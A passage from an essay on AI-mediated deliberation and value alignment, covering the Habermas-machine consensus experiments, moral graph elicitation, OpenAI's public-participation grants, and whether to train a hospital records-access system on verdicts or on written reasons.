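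1. About five people each write a short opinion in private, usually with their reasons.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system combines these predictions as in a ranked-choice election and selects the drafts that do best.
4. The participants rank the selected drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
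5. The system uses the criticisms to produce new drafts. The participants vote again and say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for success. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs and had no chance to revise their statements after criticism, so this does not show that people would prefer the machine's statements to a professional's.

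Groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average after people used the machine, but it did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the British population, support for making it easier to claim asylum rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit stayed the same.

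In its revised statements, the machine gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, more than the minority's average share of 29% in divided groups. Even so, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The machine detects whether people endorse the same statement, but not whether they share reasons for endorsing it. The second model learns from how people rank statements, and nobody asks them why. Given the opinions of the monk and the lawyer, the machine might write that health records should stay private, both out of respect for patients and to restrain greed. Both of them could rank this first even if each rejected one of the two reasons. Tessler and colleagues allow that people may endorse a statement because it sums up a fair discussion, even if it doesn't entirely match their view. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said that the group's statement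 expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Some of them may well have adopted new reasons, but the study did not record which ones did.

The participants also never argue with one another, since each writes only to the machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's theory, because Habermas did not think consensus should be the goal of deliberation. That is hard to reconcile with his 1996 essay, in which the contest for the better argument aims at agreement. A stronger version of the objection is that Habermas wanted agreement to come from the better argument, whereas the machine looks for wording it predicts people will like.

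Later work has mostly tried to extend the method or make it fairer. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that developers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight, which would at least make one moral choice visible. Participation is another difficulty. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), some groups are much less willing to accept AI in this role, and if they stay away, the statements will not reflect their views.

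*Habermolt* (2026) presents a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read and write. Unless people have time to check what their representatives say, a representative may attribute its own way of thinking to the person it represents, like a lawyer who imagines a monk who thinks like a lawyer. The original experiments also do not show how well mediation works between cultures, because all the participants lived in one country and mostly discussed its politics.

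### Moral graphs

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to get closer to people's reasons. Their method, moral graph elicitation, starts from a question that someone might put to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about whether to have an abortion. It then works as follows:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how a model should respond. If she answers with a rule or a slogan, it asks what she pays attention to when she makes such choices, or about a time when she lived by this value.
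2. The chatbot turns her answers into a "values card", a short list of things to look for, such as people with more life experience whom the girl could consult. It leaves out anything that the participant cares about only as a means.
3. The language model GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's.
4. Participants read some of these stories and say whether the person became wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation.
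5. PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages, identifies the winning values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself ranks highly.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, and produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value was placed fairly, whether or not it had won. Among women who reported having or considering an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose to the top of the ranking as more people took part, though it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can pick up relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand.

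This method detects shared reasons up to a point. A values card lists someone's reasons, meaning the considerations they think should guide an answer. The arrows build on Taylor's idea that a change of view is a gain if it corrects something in the old view. If a Baptist and an atheist accept the same card and arrow, they share a consideration and a judgment about how much it matters.

However, the participants may share nothing deeper. Edelman and colleagues report that some people who at first wanted the model to forbid the abortion because of the Bible ended up with considerations such as the girl's access to trusted mentors. They may still have believed that God forbids it, but the cards don't record this. The participants were also agreeing on how to advise the girl, which a company can use but which is much easier than agreeing on whether abortion is wrong.

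The arrows depend on how well GPT-4 tells stories. It writes each story so that the change looks like growth, and readers may approve of the story more than of the value. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. One check would be to give other readers a story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction. Americans' high ranking of informed autonomy is also unsurprising, and the researchers name Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates as countries where the method might produce different results.

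In 2024, they were already training a model on a larger graph. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which all three helped write, still relied on the American study at the end of 2025 and listed as an open question whether the method could work for larger and more diverse populations.

The moral graph was one of ten projects on public participation that each received $100,000 from OpenAI in 2023. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed all ten in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and interviewed some of the teams. Most of the projects looked for general principles with broad support that could govern a single general-purpose model. Moats and Ganguly doubt that any procedure for consulting people is neutral. At British hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s, for example, the rules of evidence sidelined activists who objected to its cost rather than its safety.

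They see more promise in smaller systems for particular uses. One team worked with African artists on an image generator that would trace each picture back to the artists whose work it drew on, so that those artists could be credited and paid. A system like this needs agreement only from the people it serves. But people will keep asking general-purpose chatbots about abortion and privacy, and those chatbots need some answer.

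### Training on verdicts or on reasons

Suppose a company runs hospitals in Thailand and the Netherlands and wants an AI system to decide who may see patients' records. A monk and a lawyer review thousands of past requests and agree on nearly all of them. The developers can train the system on these verdicts alone or include explanations of why the verdicts are right.

The best argument for using only the verdicts is that everyone involved accepts them. The monk can accept them without endorsing autonomy, and the lawyer can do so without denying the self. Neither tradition gains official standing over the other's patients. Hospital staff can check the verdicts against cases they know. If either theory is wrong, the developers have not built the mistake into the system. People who disagree about almost everything else can also start work at once, as they did on the Universal Declaration.

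The verdicts do not determine an answer to requests that differ from all the past ones, such as the historian's request for the dead actress's file. The system will still give an answer by extending some pattern in its training data that neither reviewer chose, and that pattern may not be neutral. Gabriel argued that because a common training method rewards systems for maximising a score, it is probably easier to align them with theories that tell people to maximise the good than with theories of rights. A system might therefore release the file because historians would gain and no living person would suffer, although nobody had decided that it should follow utilitarianism.

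The best argument for writing down the reasons is that people can then see them and object. If the developers tell the system to keep records closed out of respect for patients' choices, it has a basis for refusing the historian, and the staff can predict that it will. The monk can point to the sentence he rejects, which he couldn't do with an unwritten pattern. A patient disadvantaged by the rule can ask what justifies it. Edelman and colleagues add that a system that represents the justification for a value is more likely to apply it sensibly to situations nobody discussed.

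But if the written reason is autonomy, the system will decide every new case in both countries according to the lawyer's tradition. Thai doctors and patients who hear it explain its decisions in terms of autonomy every day may also start to think about privacy that way, while the Dutch hear nothing about greed or face.

The developers could instead include both reasons and let the system decide only when both lead to the same answer. It would refer other requests to a panel of patients and staff from both countries. The monk's and the lawyer's reasons led to the same answer in only one of the five new cases that tested their treaty, so the system would have to refer the other four. This works if such cases are rare and can wait, but the system still needs a rule to follow until the panel meets. If it keeps records closed until then, its decision matches the lawyer's answer when researchers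 want to override a patient's refusal, and the monk's when a patient wants to sell her own file.
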